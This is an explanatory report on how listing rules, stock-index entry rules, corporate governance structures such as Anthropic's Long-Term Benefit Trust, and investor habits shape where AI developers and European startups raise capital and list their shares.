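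Between 2008 and 2017, when Hong Kong's exchange refused such structures, 81 Chinese companies in newer industries listed in the United States although they were big enough to list in Hong Kong, according to HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026). Thirty-nine of them had weighted voting rights, and these raised $35.9 billion of the group's $38.8 billion. Alibaba's 2014 IPO alone raised $25 billion, so the total mostly reflects one company. Alibaba had tried Hong Kong first, but the exchange would not accept the partnership structure through which its managers nominated most of the board.

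Hong Kong began to accept weighted voting rights in 2018. By the end of 2025, 122 companies had listed under the new chapters of the 2018 reform, raising 34.3 percent of all IPO money in Hong Kong since then. Some of them would have listed there anyway, so not all of that money can be attributed to the reform.

In March 2026, HKEX proposed to relax its listing rules again. To list with weighted voting rights, a company had to be worth HK$40 billion, or HK$10 billion with HK$1 billion of revenue. The proposal would lower these thresholds to HK$20 billion, or HK$6 billion with HK$600 million of revenue. Companies worth at least HK$40 billion would be able to give founders 20 votes a share, up from 10. Founders normally had to own 10 percent of the company between them, but the proposal would accept 5 percent if that stake was worth at least HK$4 billion. It would also let a technology company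 use Chapter 18C even if it qualified under the ordinary rules. HKEX took comments until 8 May.

American investors have objected to unequal voting rights for years, with little success. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that unequal votes help investors, because founders of the most promising companies have the most bargaining power and so are the ones who can keep extra votes.

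### European company law

On Euronext, whether a founder can hold extra votes depends mostly on which country's law governs the company. Dutch law has long been flexible about voting rights, and in 2024 France began allowing companies to create multiple-vote shares when they go public. An EU directive from the same year requires every member state to permit such shares, but only for companies joining the more lightly regulated markets that mainly serve smaller firms.

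These differences are one reason the European Commission has proposed a single company form, EU Inc. Founders could choose it in place of a national form such as a French SAS or a German GmbH, and register online within 48 hours. Investors would then have to learn one set of rules instead of up to 27. The EU has had a common form for large companies, the Societas Europaea, since 2004, but it requires €120,000 of capital and leaves many questions to national law.

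EU Inc. would probably help young companies most, because dealing with an unfamiliar legal form costs a lot relative to a small investment. It would do less for a developer of Mistral's size, because investors such as Samsung can afford French lawyers and a new company form does not add buyers to the Paris stock market. Tax, employment and insolvency rules would also remain largely national.

### Disclosure and the number of shares to sell

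A company that goes public has to publish a prospectus and then regular accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) showed rivals and customers its costs in detail, while OpenAI, which is still private, can choose what to publish. Disclosure can also help governments learn what a developer is doing, although securities regulators designed it for investors.

Exchanges have reduced the early part of this burden. American companies can submit a draft confidentially, as Anthropic did, and publish it only when they are fairly sure of going ahead. Hong Kong has let specialist technology companies do the same since 2025, and HKEX's March proposals would extend the option to every applicant.

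Most exchanges also require the public to hold a minimum share of the company, because a stock with few tradable shares can move sharply on small orders. For a very large company, a percentage minimum can require an enormous sale. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its IPO price, before counting stock options and similar claims, so selling 10 percent would have raised about $110 billion. It initially sold $81.3 billion worth, or a little over 7 percent. Anthropic might still have met the rules in London and on Euronext, which count some existing small shareholders as part of the public, but Nasdaq did not hold it to a percentage minimum.

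### Zhipu and MiniMax go to Hong Kong

Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, first planned to list in mainland China. It turned to Hong Kong after meeting obstacles there, according to Caixin's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025). Zhipu's revenue was about 312 million yuan in 2024, slightly more than the 300 million yuan that one of the STAR Market's listing tests requires, so the written revenue requirement was probably not the main obstacle. Chinese regulators also decide which applications go forward and when.

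Zhipu needed to raise money soon because it lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, mostly on research and computing, with revenue of only 191 million yuan. Its 2024 revenue was too low for Hong Kong's ordinary listing route, which requires HK$500 million in revenue from a company without profits, but high enough for the lower of Chapter 18C's two thresholds.

MiniMax had revenue of 208 million yuan in 2024, or about HK$225 million. This was just under the HK$250 million revenue threshold, so it needed a market value of at least HK$8 billion to list. It also wanted weighted voting rights, which required a value of at least HK$40 billion. Investors had valued it at $4.24 billion (about HK$33 billion) in August 2025, which would have been too low for those rights, but at its IPO price it was worth about HK$50 billion. In a weaker market, its founder might have had to choose between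 listing and having weighted voting rights.

Zhipu began trading on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. Zhipu raised about HK$4.3 billion ($560 million) and MiniMax about HK$4.8 billion ($620 million). Together with two Chinese chip designers that listed in the same fortnight, they raised HK$17.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026). The four companies went from listing hearing to IPO in about three weeks.

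These sums are small by American standards. MiniMax's IPO raised less than one percent of what Anthropic raised in its private round in May. But listing gave both companies a market price and a way to sell more shares, and MiniMax's share price had more than quadrupled by June, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. By then both companies were preparing a second listing on the mainland, so Hong Kong may be a first step rather than a substitute for Shanghai. Mainland companies also need Beijing's approval to list offshore.

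### Getting into the index

A company that lists on an exchange does not automatically join a stock index, a list of shares used to measure a market. Index funds buy the shares in the index they follow, in proportion to each share's weight. American index and other passive funds held $19.4 trillion at the end of 2025, more than funds whose managers pick shares, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Passive Support?*. A company in a major index therefore gains many buyers who do not judge whether its price is reasonable.

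Nasdaq runs a stock exchange and the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed there. It used to add new companies to the index mostly once a year, in December, and only after they had traded for at least three months, as Ashurst's *Nasdaq Proposes New "Fast Entry" Rule for the Nasdaq-100 Index* explains. So a company that went public in November would normally have waited more than a year to join the index.

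From May 2026, a new company can join the index after 15 trading days if it is large enough to rank among the 40 biggest members. Nasdaq (2026) also dropped the rule that at least 10 percent of a company's shares had to be available for trading (the free float). Instead, it limits the value used to calculate a company's weight to three times the value of its free float, after first proposing five times.

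FTSE Russell went further on timing by letting large newly listed companies enter its main Russell indexes after their fifth trading day instead of waiting for a quarterly review, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Gets a Route for Faster FTSE Russell Index Inclusion* (2026). CRSP, whose indexes guide more than $3 trillion of Vanguard's funds, already had a five-day rule.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, decided in June to leave its entry rules unchanged. It had considered cutting its waiting period for newly public companies from twelve months to six, and it also rejected exceptions for very large companies, according to Veiga (2026), in *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*. A company must still have made a profit over the past year and have its headquarters in the United States. The headquarters rule matters for a government hoping to keep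 a developer, because a French company could list on Nasdaq and join the Nasdaq-100 with its head office in Paris, but it could not join the S&P 500 without moving.

### How much the index funds must buy

The amount that index funds buy depends on the company's weight and on how much money follows the index:

purchases = money tracking the index × company's weight

For a company with a small float, the index weight depends on three times the float's value, up to the full value of its listed shares. In a July FAQ, Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion that has sold 6 percent of its shares, so its float is worth $60 billion. Three times the float is $180 billion, which would have given the company a weight of about 1 percent in March. If funds with $600 billion follow the index, they must buy about $6 billion of the company's shares, or 10 percent of the float.

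The result is the same for a larger or smaller company. If the float doubles, the weight and the purchases roughly double, so the funds still need about a tenth of the tradable shares. This holds until the float exceeds a third of the company's shares, when the limit no longer applies.

The old rule required a float of at least 10 percent, so a $1 trillion company with a 9 percent float could not enter the index, while one with a 10 percent float entered at its full value. Nasdaq's figures imply that the company with the 10 percent float would have had a weight of about 5.6 percent, and that funds tracking the index would have bought about $33 billion of its stock, a third of its tradable shares. Under the new rule, the same funds would buy about $10 billion of its stock.

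Anthropic is the first large AI developer to which this applies directly. It will join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, and funds that track the index will need to buy its shares. A JPMorgan analyst expects them to buy more than $12 billion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives a figure of roughly $6 billion, and puts the money tracking the index at more than $800 billion. The shares sold in the IPO were worth about $136 billion at the closing price on December 3, so the funds would need between 4 and 9 percent of them.

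### Whether the index providers bent their rules

Critics say that the index companies changed their rules for a handful of businesses, and the size test supports this. In February, a company had to be worth about $113 billion to qualify for Nasdaq's fast route, and Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* lists only five private companies that might reach that level this year: SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stripe and Databricks. Nasdaq also had a commercial reason to make the Nasdaq-100 easier to join. It competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings, and some companies have switched exchanges partly to enter the index, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

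The more serious worry is that index fund investors could overpay. If traders know that index funds must buy a stock in three weeks, they can buy it first and sell it to the funds at a higher price. Buyers at the IPO may then care less whether the price is reasonable, and the company and its early investors can sell for more. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told the Clark Center that this could transfer money from index fund investors to the companies going public. *Letter Type B*, a form letter that opponents sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, argues that the shorter wait removes the time markets need to find a fair price.

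Nasdaq replied that the companies now going public are older, larger and better known than those for which it designed the waiting period, and that heavy trading helps the market settle on a price sooner. On small floats, it said critics had misunderstood the old system, which gave companies their full weight once their float passed 10 percent. This is a good answer for companies with floats between 10 and 33 percent, since index funds now buy less of them, but it does not address companies below 10 percent, which the old rule excluded.

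When the Clark Center polled finance professors during the consultation, more than half, weighted by their confidence, thought that fast entry and the removal of the float minimum were consistent with the aims of index investing. Only 19 percent thought the changes would make index investors measurably better off, and 43 percent disagreed.

The first two large cases do not settle whether investors benefit when index funds wait longer to buy newly listed shares. SpaceX's shares rose about 50 percent in three days and then lost nearly all of that gain within days, so the 15-day wait kept Nasdaq-100 funds from buying at the peak. Anthropic's shares were still below their IPO price at the close of their fifth trading day and had risen to $121 by the tenth, so funds following a five-day rule would have paid less than those following the Nasdaq-100.

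### The two largest IPOs

SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, went public on June 12 with plans to raise up to $75 billion. It had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion, according to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026), so an exchange that required profits would have rejected it. It joined the Nasdaq-100 on July 7, immediately after its fifteenth trading day.

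Anthropic's IPO in November was larger. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and the company raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The banks that handled the sale could buy up to 15 percent more shares, which accounts for the final total of 1.127 billion and brings the public sale to about $93.5 billion. Existing holders sold some of the shares, so part of that money went to them.

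Anthropic raised far more by selling a small stake than all the European funds described earlier could supply, and the public buyers got very little power over the company. Nasdaq's rules and Delaware's company law made this possible.

### Fitting the Long-Term Benefit Trust into the rules

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people who have no financial stake in the company and who choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic set it up in 2023 because ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders, while AI could affect many people who own no shares. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

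Three parts of Delaware law support the arrangement. The public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but nobody outside the company can use it to remove them. Delaware also lets a company create a class of shares whose holder elects particular directors, and Anthropic gave the Trust such a class, called Class T. Finally, a Delaware trust can pursue a purpose without named beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. Governments and members of the public do not have that right.

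At first, the Trust could choose one of five directors, and its share grew with time and fundraising. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

The seven founders also own a company that holds a single Class F share. This share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share follows the public vote, and it disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, as Lichtenberg explains.

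Nasdaq accepts this because it treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", meaning that one holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors. Controlled companies do not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations, but they still need an independent audit committee. Nasdaq also bars listed companies from reducing the voting rights of existing public shareholders. Anthropic avoided that problem by arranging to issue the Class F share just before the IPO, so the public bought shares whose votes were already limited.

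Hong Kong's rules would make this much harder. The founders together own about 13 percent of Anthropic, so ten votes a share would give them around 60 percent of the votes today. But they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave them with under 3 percent of the company and about 21 percent of the votes. Their Nasdaq structure, by contrast, lets them keep control after giving away most of their shares. Hong Kong also ties extra votes to a real ownership stake, so it would probably object to a trust with no economic interest choosing most of the board.

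The voting structure makes the limits on the Trust's power more important. Morley and colleagues write that, from the start, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust can therefore restrain Anthropic's management most of the time, but not if the founders and staff unite against it.

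## Judging whether local investors will accept the risk

A stock exchange can admit a company that loses billions of dollars a year, but investors still have to buy the shares. Founders and officials often blame Europe's shortage of buyers on its investor culture, usually meaning that Europeans dislike risk. Almost any outcome fits this explanation, so an adviser can test it only after breaking it down into specific habits that leave a record.

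### Four habits and how to measure them

A frontier developer needs investors who will fund years of losses, leave founders in control, and write off failures. Those investors must also employ people who can value technology that does not yet make money.

| Habit | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Funding years of losses | Pension funds' share in equities and in venture funds; share of IPOs by loss-making companies | Legal limits on pension funds may explain a low share |
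| Accepting founder control | Share of IPOs that give founders extra votes | Company law or exchange rules may forbid extra votes |
| Writing off failures | How often companies raise money at a lower price than before (a down round); how cheaply funds sell old stakes | Few prices fall during a boom |
| Employing specialists | Number of analysts who follow each listed company | A count says little about skill |

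Swiss investors provide very little venture funding. Swiss pension funds have only 0.2 percent of their money in venture capital, far less than pension funds in other countries, according to Bilanz's *Vorsorge-Milliarden fehlen in Schweizer Start-ups* (2026). They manage more than a trillion francs, so this comes to a little over 2 billion. Yet they invest heavily in listed Swiss companies, putting over 30 percent of their equity investments into domestic shares in 2024, according to *Evaluating the Aspects of a Swiss versus a US Listing*, a brochure from SIX, the operator of the Swiss stock exchange. Sieber (2026) writes in *Switzerland Finances the Research — Others Reap the Returns* that Swiss companies built on new science get most of their growth money from abroad.

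American public pension funds committed $100.9 billion to private equity in 2025, 24 percent more than the year before (Didymus 2026, *Public pensions lifted PE commitments 24% last year to $100.9bn*), even though the private equity funds they had already invested in were paying little back. Private equity also includes buyouts of established companies, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the Swiss 0.2 percent.

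Ritter's count of IPOs with several classes of shares is a fair measure of how far American investors accept founder control. A European count would partly reflect what the law allows, so private deals are a better guide there. For example, an adviser can look at who appoints the board after a large funding round.

Investors' willingness to write off failures is easiest to see when prices fall. Suppose a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a company. The company later needs more money, but investors now value it at only $400 million. The fund's stake is worth $40 million at most, and its manager has to report the loss. A manager unwilling to do so may block the new round, even if the company could recover. *Institutionelle Investoren flüchten aus alten Venture-Fonds* (Geschwill, 2026) describes pension plans and foundations selling older venture stakes at steep discounts while money flows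 into new funds for AI startups. These investors are willing to take a loss and invest again. They may also be following a fashion, in which case AI developers could lose them just as quickly.

SIX counted the analysts following companies that had raised more than €100 million in an IPO since 2015. Among those worth over $5 billion, American companies had 21 analysts, European companies outside Switzerland had 16, and Swiss companies had 12. Foreign companies listed in the United States had 17, so a large Swiss company might gain about five analysts by listing there, while one from elsewhere in Europe would gain about one. SIX argues that the quality of analysts matters more than their number. That is reasonable, and specialist investors do provide good analysis in biotechnology, but SIX also has an interest in making this argument because its companies have fewer analysts.

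Surveys of attitudes are weaker evidence than any of these measures. dpn's *Europäische Investoren stehen Alternatives aufgeschlossener gegenüber als ihre US-Pendants* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs Asset Management found wealthy Europeans more open than wealthy Americans to alternative investments, which include private equity. Goldman sells such investments, and people do not always do what they tell a pollster. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that Europeans simply dislike risk.

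### Banks, markets and kinds of innovation

One explanation for different habits is that countries have different financial systems. Companies in bank-based systems, such as Germany's or Japan's, have traditionally raised most of their outside money from banks that know them well. Companies in market-based systems, such as America's or Britain's, rely more on selling shares and bonds to many investors. Bank staff learn to look for reasons a company might fail, because lenders do not share in a borrower's success. Share investors do, so they learn to look for the rare large success.

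In *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Hall and Soskice built a broader theory around this contrast. They distinguished liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, from coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan. Companies in liberal market economies deal with investors, workers and other companies mainly through competitive markets, while those in coordinated market economies rely more on long-term relationships.

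The theory's main idea is that a country's institutions support one another. German banks could lend patiently because they had inside knowledge of companies. Patient lenders let companies keep their staff through bad years, and workers with secure jobs had good reason to learn skills that were useful in only one industry. Hall and Soskice argued that this system suits incremental innovation, the steady improvement of products such as machine tools. In a liberal market economy, companies can hire and fire quickly and investors can move their money quickly, which suits radical innovation in fields such as software and biotechnology.

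On this view, Germany would struggle to copy American venture capital because its labour law, training system and company boards all favour something else. It might not need to copy it, though. *Varieties of Capitalism* (Hall, 2015) explains that this view rejects the claim that there is one best route to economic success.

The best-known challenge is Mark Zachary Taylor's *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (2004). He found that the data did not support the predictions about radical and incremental innovation, and that the evidence in their favour depended heavily on including the United States. If so, Britain cannot expect American results just because it also has market-based finance. The American advantage may come from something that other liberal market economies lack, such as a market as large or a venture capital industry that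 started as early.

*Comparative institutional advantage* (2018) calls itself an obituary for this part of the theory and considers many of its arguments outdated. But Taylor tested what kinds of technology countries invent, so his result leaves open whether bank-based systems make it harder to fund a company through years of losses.

### What changed when European startups moved

In *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape*, Weik (2023) tested what the United States offers startups by comparing the results, up to 2021, of European startups that moved there with those of startups that stayed. His sample was 11,066 startups from 17 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2014. He traced their headquarters by hand through websites, archived web pages, news articles and business registers, and found that 555 had moved to the United States.

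Startups choose whether to move to America, so those that move differ from those that stay. Weik argues that the startups with the most to gain are the most likely to go, and he shows that the movers already looked stronger on several measures when they first raised money. He reasons that the gap between the two groups should therefore overstate the benefit of moving. If there is no gap on some measure, such as sales, staying in Europe is probably not holding startups back on that measure.

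The movers and stayers both began with about $6 million in funding on average, but by the sixth year the movers had raised $24 million and the stayers $12 million. After Weik controlled for differences such as industry, country and the size of the first round, the movers had still raised about 86 percent more. Their sales were no higher than the stayers', and their losses in the sixth year were $1.5 million to $2.2 million larger, depending on the controls.

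The movers were also no more likely to go public. Those that did were 11.2 years old on average, compared with 8.6 for similar companies that stayed in Europe, and were worth about 4.4 times as much. Weik concludes that American startups benefit mainly from more venture capital and a greater tolerance for losses, and that Europe's product and IPO markets do little harm.

The claim about tolerance is the weaker part of this conclusion. When Weik compares startups that raised the same total amount, the difference in losses falls from $1.5 million to $0.4 million and is no longer statistically significant. A company can lose only the money it has been given, so we would expect larger funding rounds to lead to larger losses. American investors may still write larger cheques because they mind losses less, but we cannot tell from Weik's data whether they are bolder or have more to spend.

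The finding of no gap in sales is also open to doubt. Moving disrupts a company, and some startups may move because they sell poorly at home, so either could hide a real American advantage. An earlier study of Israeli startups, which Weik discusses, found broader benefits from moving, including a better chance of being bought. When Weik paired each mover with a similar startup that stayed, the movers still raised 72 to 112 percent more, while the differences in sales, losses and exits mostly became insignificant. He does not claim that even this comparison shows cause and effect.

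For AI developers, the main limit is scale. Anthropic's May round was about 2,700 times what the average company that moved raised in six years. Weik's evidence that European stock markets are good enough comes from companies that never tried to sell tens of billions of dollars of shares.

### Whether American investors pay more

Weik's figures also bear on a common argument for listing in New York, that American investors pay higher prices. His movers were worth 4.4 times as much at their IPOs, mostly because they were larger. They had roughly three to four times the revenue, so investors paid only somewhat more for each dollar of sales.

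Two European exchange operators go further. Euronext's *The European Advantage* claims that European companies listed on its exchanges have higher valuations and better share performance after the IPO than those listed in the United States, with comparable liquidity. SIX claims that Swiss and American shares trade at similar valuations after adjusting for growth. Both operators compete with Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange for these listings, so they have a commercial interest in these claims.

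SIX's adjustment starts with the price-earnings ratio, which is a company's share price divided by its profit per share. It then divides that by the expected long-term growth rate:

PEG = price-earnings ratio ÷ expected annual growth of earnings, in percent

A company that trades at 30 times its earnings and is expected to grow by 15 percent a year has a PEG of 2, as does one that trades at 20 times its earnings and is expected to grow by 10 percent. On this measure, American and European companies look similar, especially if the seven largest American technology companies are excluded. SIX adds that small Swiss companies trade at about 26 times expected earnings, compared with about 18 for the Russell 2000, an index of small American companies.

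These comparisons are of little use to an AI developer. A company with losses has no meaningful price-earnings ratio, and SIX left out some extreme values from a company that was just becoming profitable. SIX also compares national indexes made up of different businesses, but a founder wants to know what the same company would be worth in each place. Euronext's comparison has a related problem, because few European companies list in America and those that do may be unusually risky. BioNTech and CureVac, for example, were developing vaccines with an unproven technology when they chose Nasdaq.

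SIX points out that a company listing in Zurich can use an American rule known as 144A to sell shares to large American institutions without registering with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Local investors therefore do not have to carry all the risk of a local listing, which they would struggle to do for a very large developer. SIX estimates the money dedicated to Swiss shares at $207 billion, and Anthropic's initial sale of $81.3 billion would have taken about 40 percent of it.

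### Whether culture is only the effect of rules

If rules produce investors' habits, a government can change those habits by changing the rules. The strongest example is the 1979 clarification of American pension rules, after which pension funds became the main source of new venture money in less than a decade. American attitudes to risk are unlikely to have changed that much in that time. The capital gains tax cut may also have contributed, but it was a rule change too.

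Switzerland is a less encouraging example. In 2022 it gave pension funds a separate allowance of up to 5 percent of their assets for unlisted Swiss investments, which had previously shared a limit with hedge funds and other alternatives. Four years later, the funds have only 0.2 percent in venture capital, so they have hardly used the allowance. This suggests that the legal limit was not holding them back. The low share may not reflect natural timidity, since trustees still answer for their costs and any shortfall, and few have experience choosing venture funds.

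The effects of tax and insolvency rules are harder to judge. Germany used to cancel a company's accumulated tax losses when new investors bought most of its shares, which penalised startups that raise money repeatedly. It relaxed this rule in 2016, and in 2020 cut the time before a bankrupt person's remaining debts lapse from six years to three. Very low interest rates were pushing money into startups everywhere in both years, so any growth that followed is hard to attribute to the reforms. Insolvency law also matters more to founders than to investors, who can lose only what they invested.

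Governments have tried supplying the money themselves. Weik cites a count of 755 national schemes to support venture capital between 2010 and 2019, with combined budgets of $156 billion a year, slightly more than private funds provided. American venture capital still accounted for more than half of the world total between 2012 and 2022.

New exchanges have not been enough either. Georg Licht, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, says in ZEW's *There Is a Void Between the Start-up and Flotation of High-Tech Companies* that Europe's several attempts to copy Nasdaq essentially all failed or stalled. The best known is Frankfurt's Neuer Markt, which opened in 1997. German savers eagerly bought shares there, and more than 300 companies listed. Its main index then lost over 90 percent of its value, and the exchange closed the market in 2003. The savers' enthusiasm is evidence against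 the view that Germans have always avoided risky shares. Their losses may have made them more cautious, and a new rule cannot quickly undo that.

An adviser can therefore ask whether current rules would penalize a pension manager for investing in a developer. If so, as with Britain's cap on fees, changing the rules is a sensible start. If not, and managers still don't invest, the country probably lacks people who know how to choose such investments, and training or attracting them will take years.

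Weik and Licht disagree about where a government should begin. Weik would concentrate on venture capital, because the companies he studied that moved abroad gained little else by leaving. Licht thinks Europe also needs an exchange with investors who understand young technology companies, and warns that without one, Germany's public fund for startups will remain "a key route to Nasdaq". A government that mainly wants successful companies could follow Weik's advice, but Licht's is more relevant if it wants them to list at home.

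## Testing whether capital really moves companies between countries

Weik's comparison of movers and stayers measured what European startups gained in America but did not explain why they moved. A founder might move to be near customers and then find it easier to raise money, in which case more capital at home would not have kept the company there. Several research groups have counted moves and looked for their causes, and their main counts differ by a factor of four.

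### How often companies move

*Venture capital and the international relocation of startups* (2024), by Weik, Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun, gives the most careful count of startups that move abroad. It covers nearly the same 11,000 or so European startups as Weik's other comparison, but includes moves to any country. About 6 percent moved their headquarters abroad, and 85 percent of those went to the United States.

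The movers accounted for 17 percent of the value that all the startups created, but that figure is less reliable than the 6 percent. The version in Weik's dissertation gave 14 percent, based on companies' values at their IPOs, and only 28 of the 647 movers had an IPO. One more mover worth $10 billion would have raised that 14 percent to nearly 18 percent.

*The new argonauts* (Shi, Sorenson and Waguespack, 2024) followed nearly 76,000 venture-backed companies from 147 countries between 2002 and 2022. Only 1,078 of them, or 1.4 percent, moved abroad after their first funding round, about half to the United States. American startups also left, most often for Canada, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Do Startups Make International Moves?* Countries that gained many startups also lost many, so *The new argonauts* compares the flows to international trade.

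*New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an intermediate relocation rate of 3.3 to 4.3 percent for European venture-backed startups. The rate for comparable startups without venture capital was 0.3 to 0.5 percent. According to Science|Business, the rate also varied by country, from 1.9 percent in Italy and Spain to 14.9 percent in Romania.

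The worldwide count is low partly because it includes American startups, which rarely leave, and partly because it omits moves before the first funding round, which made up about a sixth of the moves in Weik's records. But the gap between the two studies remains on individual routes. Shi and his co-authors found 61 startups that moved to the United States from Britain and 26 from France. Weik's team found 170 and 95, even though it covered only companies that first raised money between 2000 and 2014.

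The two estimates probably differ because the studies detected moves differently. Commercial databases usually record one address per company, and their providers do not actively look for changes. Shi and his co-authors compared 16 copies of a database, downloaded over 20 years, so they could see a move only if the provider had updated the address. Weik's team checked each company by hand. Shi's 1.4 percent is therefore probably too low, and even Weik's 6 percent leaves out startups that never had a European investor.

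Higher figures come from narrower groups or broader definitions. Mind the Bridge's *Scaleup Migration?* estimates that about 14 percent of European scaleups (startups that have begun to grow quickly) have their headquarters abroad and substantial operations at home. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) cites a figure of nearly 30 percent for European "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion, between 2008 and 2021. That figure can't be applied to promising startups in general, because it counts only those that succeeded, and moving may have helped some of them raise the money to do so.

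### What moves with the company

Many moves begin with a "flip", in which the founders set up a new parent company abroad, usually in Delaware, and exchange their shares in the original company for shares in the new one. The original company becomes a subsidiary, and its staff can keep working in the same building. Some of the founders European Investment Bank researchers interviewed had an American parent that was little more than a shell, which made the business look American to investors and customers.

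All 71 companies in the bank's analysis had moved only partly, typically hiring salespeople in America and keeping their engineers in Europe. Domnick and colleagues likewise found that 97 percent of movers kept some operations at home, and that only about three-quarters of their chief executives moved.

Weik's team found a much larger shift among the most successful companies. When they went public, companies that had moved had on average 56 percent of their staff in the United States, 35 percent in the country where they started and 9 percent elsewhere, while companies that stayed had 92 percent at home.

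These findings are compatible because most of the companies in the bank's interviews were at an early stage, while companies in Weik's data were typically about 11 years old at their IPO. A startup can keep its laboratory at home and still do most of its later hiring abroad. The movers were larger, averaging 367 employees against 217 for companies that stayed. If the average shares of employees at home apply to the average company, a mover had about 130 people at home and a stayer about 200, so the home country kept more jobs than the percentages suggest.

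Foreign investors can also take control of a company that never moves. In another part of the dissertation, Weik, Braun and Achleitner estimate that about 35 percent of the value created by European startups, more than $130 billion, went to American buyers or American stock exchanges. Companies with at least one foreign investor were sold or listed abroad 24.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.5 percent for those with only domestic investors. DeepMind's sale is an example, and it would not appear in a count of companies that moved their headquarters.

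Counts that include such sales produce very different results. *Post-Investment Migration of Canadian Venture Capital-Backed New Technology-Based Firms* found that nearly half of successful venture capital exits from Canadian companies led to migration. Its 14 case studies suggest that the companies' activities in Canada declined after foreigners bought them.

### Whether foreign investors cause the moves

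In Weik's data, 17 percent of startups with an American investor in their first round moved, compared with 5 percent of the others. This gap could arise in two ways without American money causing any moves. American investors may choose startups that would have moved to America anyway, which is called selection. Or startups may move first and meet their American investors there, which is called reverse causation.

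Randomly assigning investors to startups would settle the question, but nobody can run that experiment, so Weik's team made a series of comparisons instead.

| Comparison | What it does | Extra chance of moving with an American investor | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Compares startups with and without an American investor | 12 percentage points | Investors may choose startups that already plan to leave |
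| With controls | Adjusts for the size of the round, founders' experience, American patents and trademarks, and similar traits | 10 points | Plans that leave no record |
| Matched | Compares only startups that look nearly identical on these traits | 11 points | The same, and 45 percent of American-funded startups had no match |
| Instrument | Uses only differences in how active American investors were in each country and year | 20 points | A wide margin of error, from about 1 to 40 points |

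The first three estimates are close together, which is some evidence against selection. If American investors had mainly picked startups with American patents, trademarks or experienced founders, adjusting for these traits would have shrunk the gap much more. But the adjustment doesn't account for a founder's private wish to live in San Francisco.

The fourth comparison is meant to avoid this problem by using an instrument, which is something that affects whether a startup gets an American investor but has no other link to whether it moves. The instrument is the share of other startups in the same country and year that had American money. For example, an Irish founder who raised money while Americans were investing heavily in Ireland was more likely to get an American investor. However, Americans may invest in Ireland because its startups are becoming more interested in America, in which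 case the instrument has the same flaw as the simple comparison.

To deal with reverse causation, the team compared each startup's chance of moving in the years around an American investment with its chance in the year before the investment. The chance rose by 2.7 percentage points in the year of the investment and stayed higher for a few years, and there was no clear rise beforehand.

The pattern in the raw dates is less clear. Of the 340 companies that moved and had an American venture investor at some point, 145 moved in a year before their first American investment, 98 in the same year and 97 in a later year. Of the 145, 49 moved in the year just before the investment, which the team used as its baseline.

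Even these early moves may have been made to raise money. In the European Investment Bank's interviews, 11 companies said investors had asked them to move, and other founders moved because they expected future investors to ask. A founder who moves to attract an investor does so before the investment, so the order of events cannot show whether the founder moved for money or for another reason.

The companies' destinations are better evidence. A Californian investor raised a startup's chance of moving to California by 21 percentage points and had no measurable effect on moves to New York or Massachusetts. A New York investor raised the chance of moving to New York by about 9 points. Shi and his co-authors also found that a company's existing investors and their connections were the best predictors of where it went. A startup looking only for American customers would have little reason to move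 to its investor's state in particular, although a founder who wanted to live in California might have looked for investors there.

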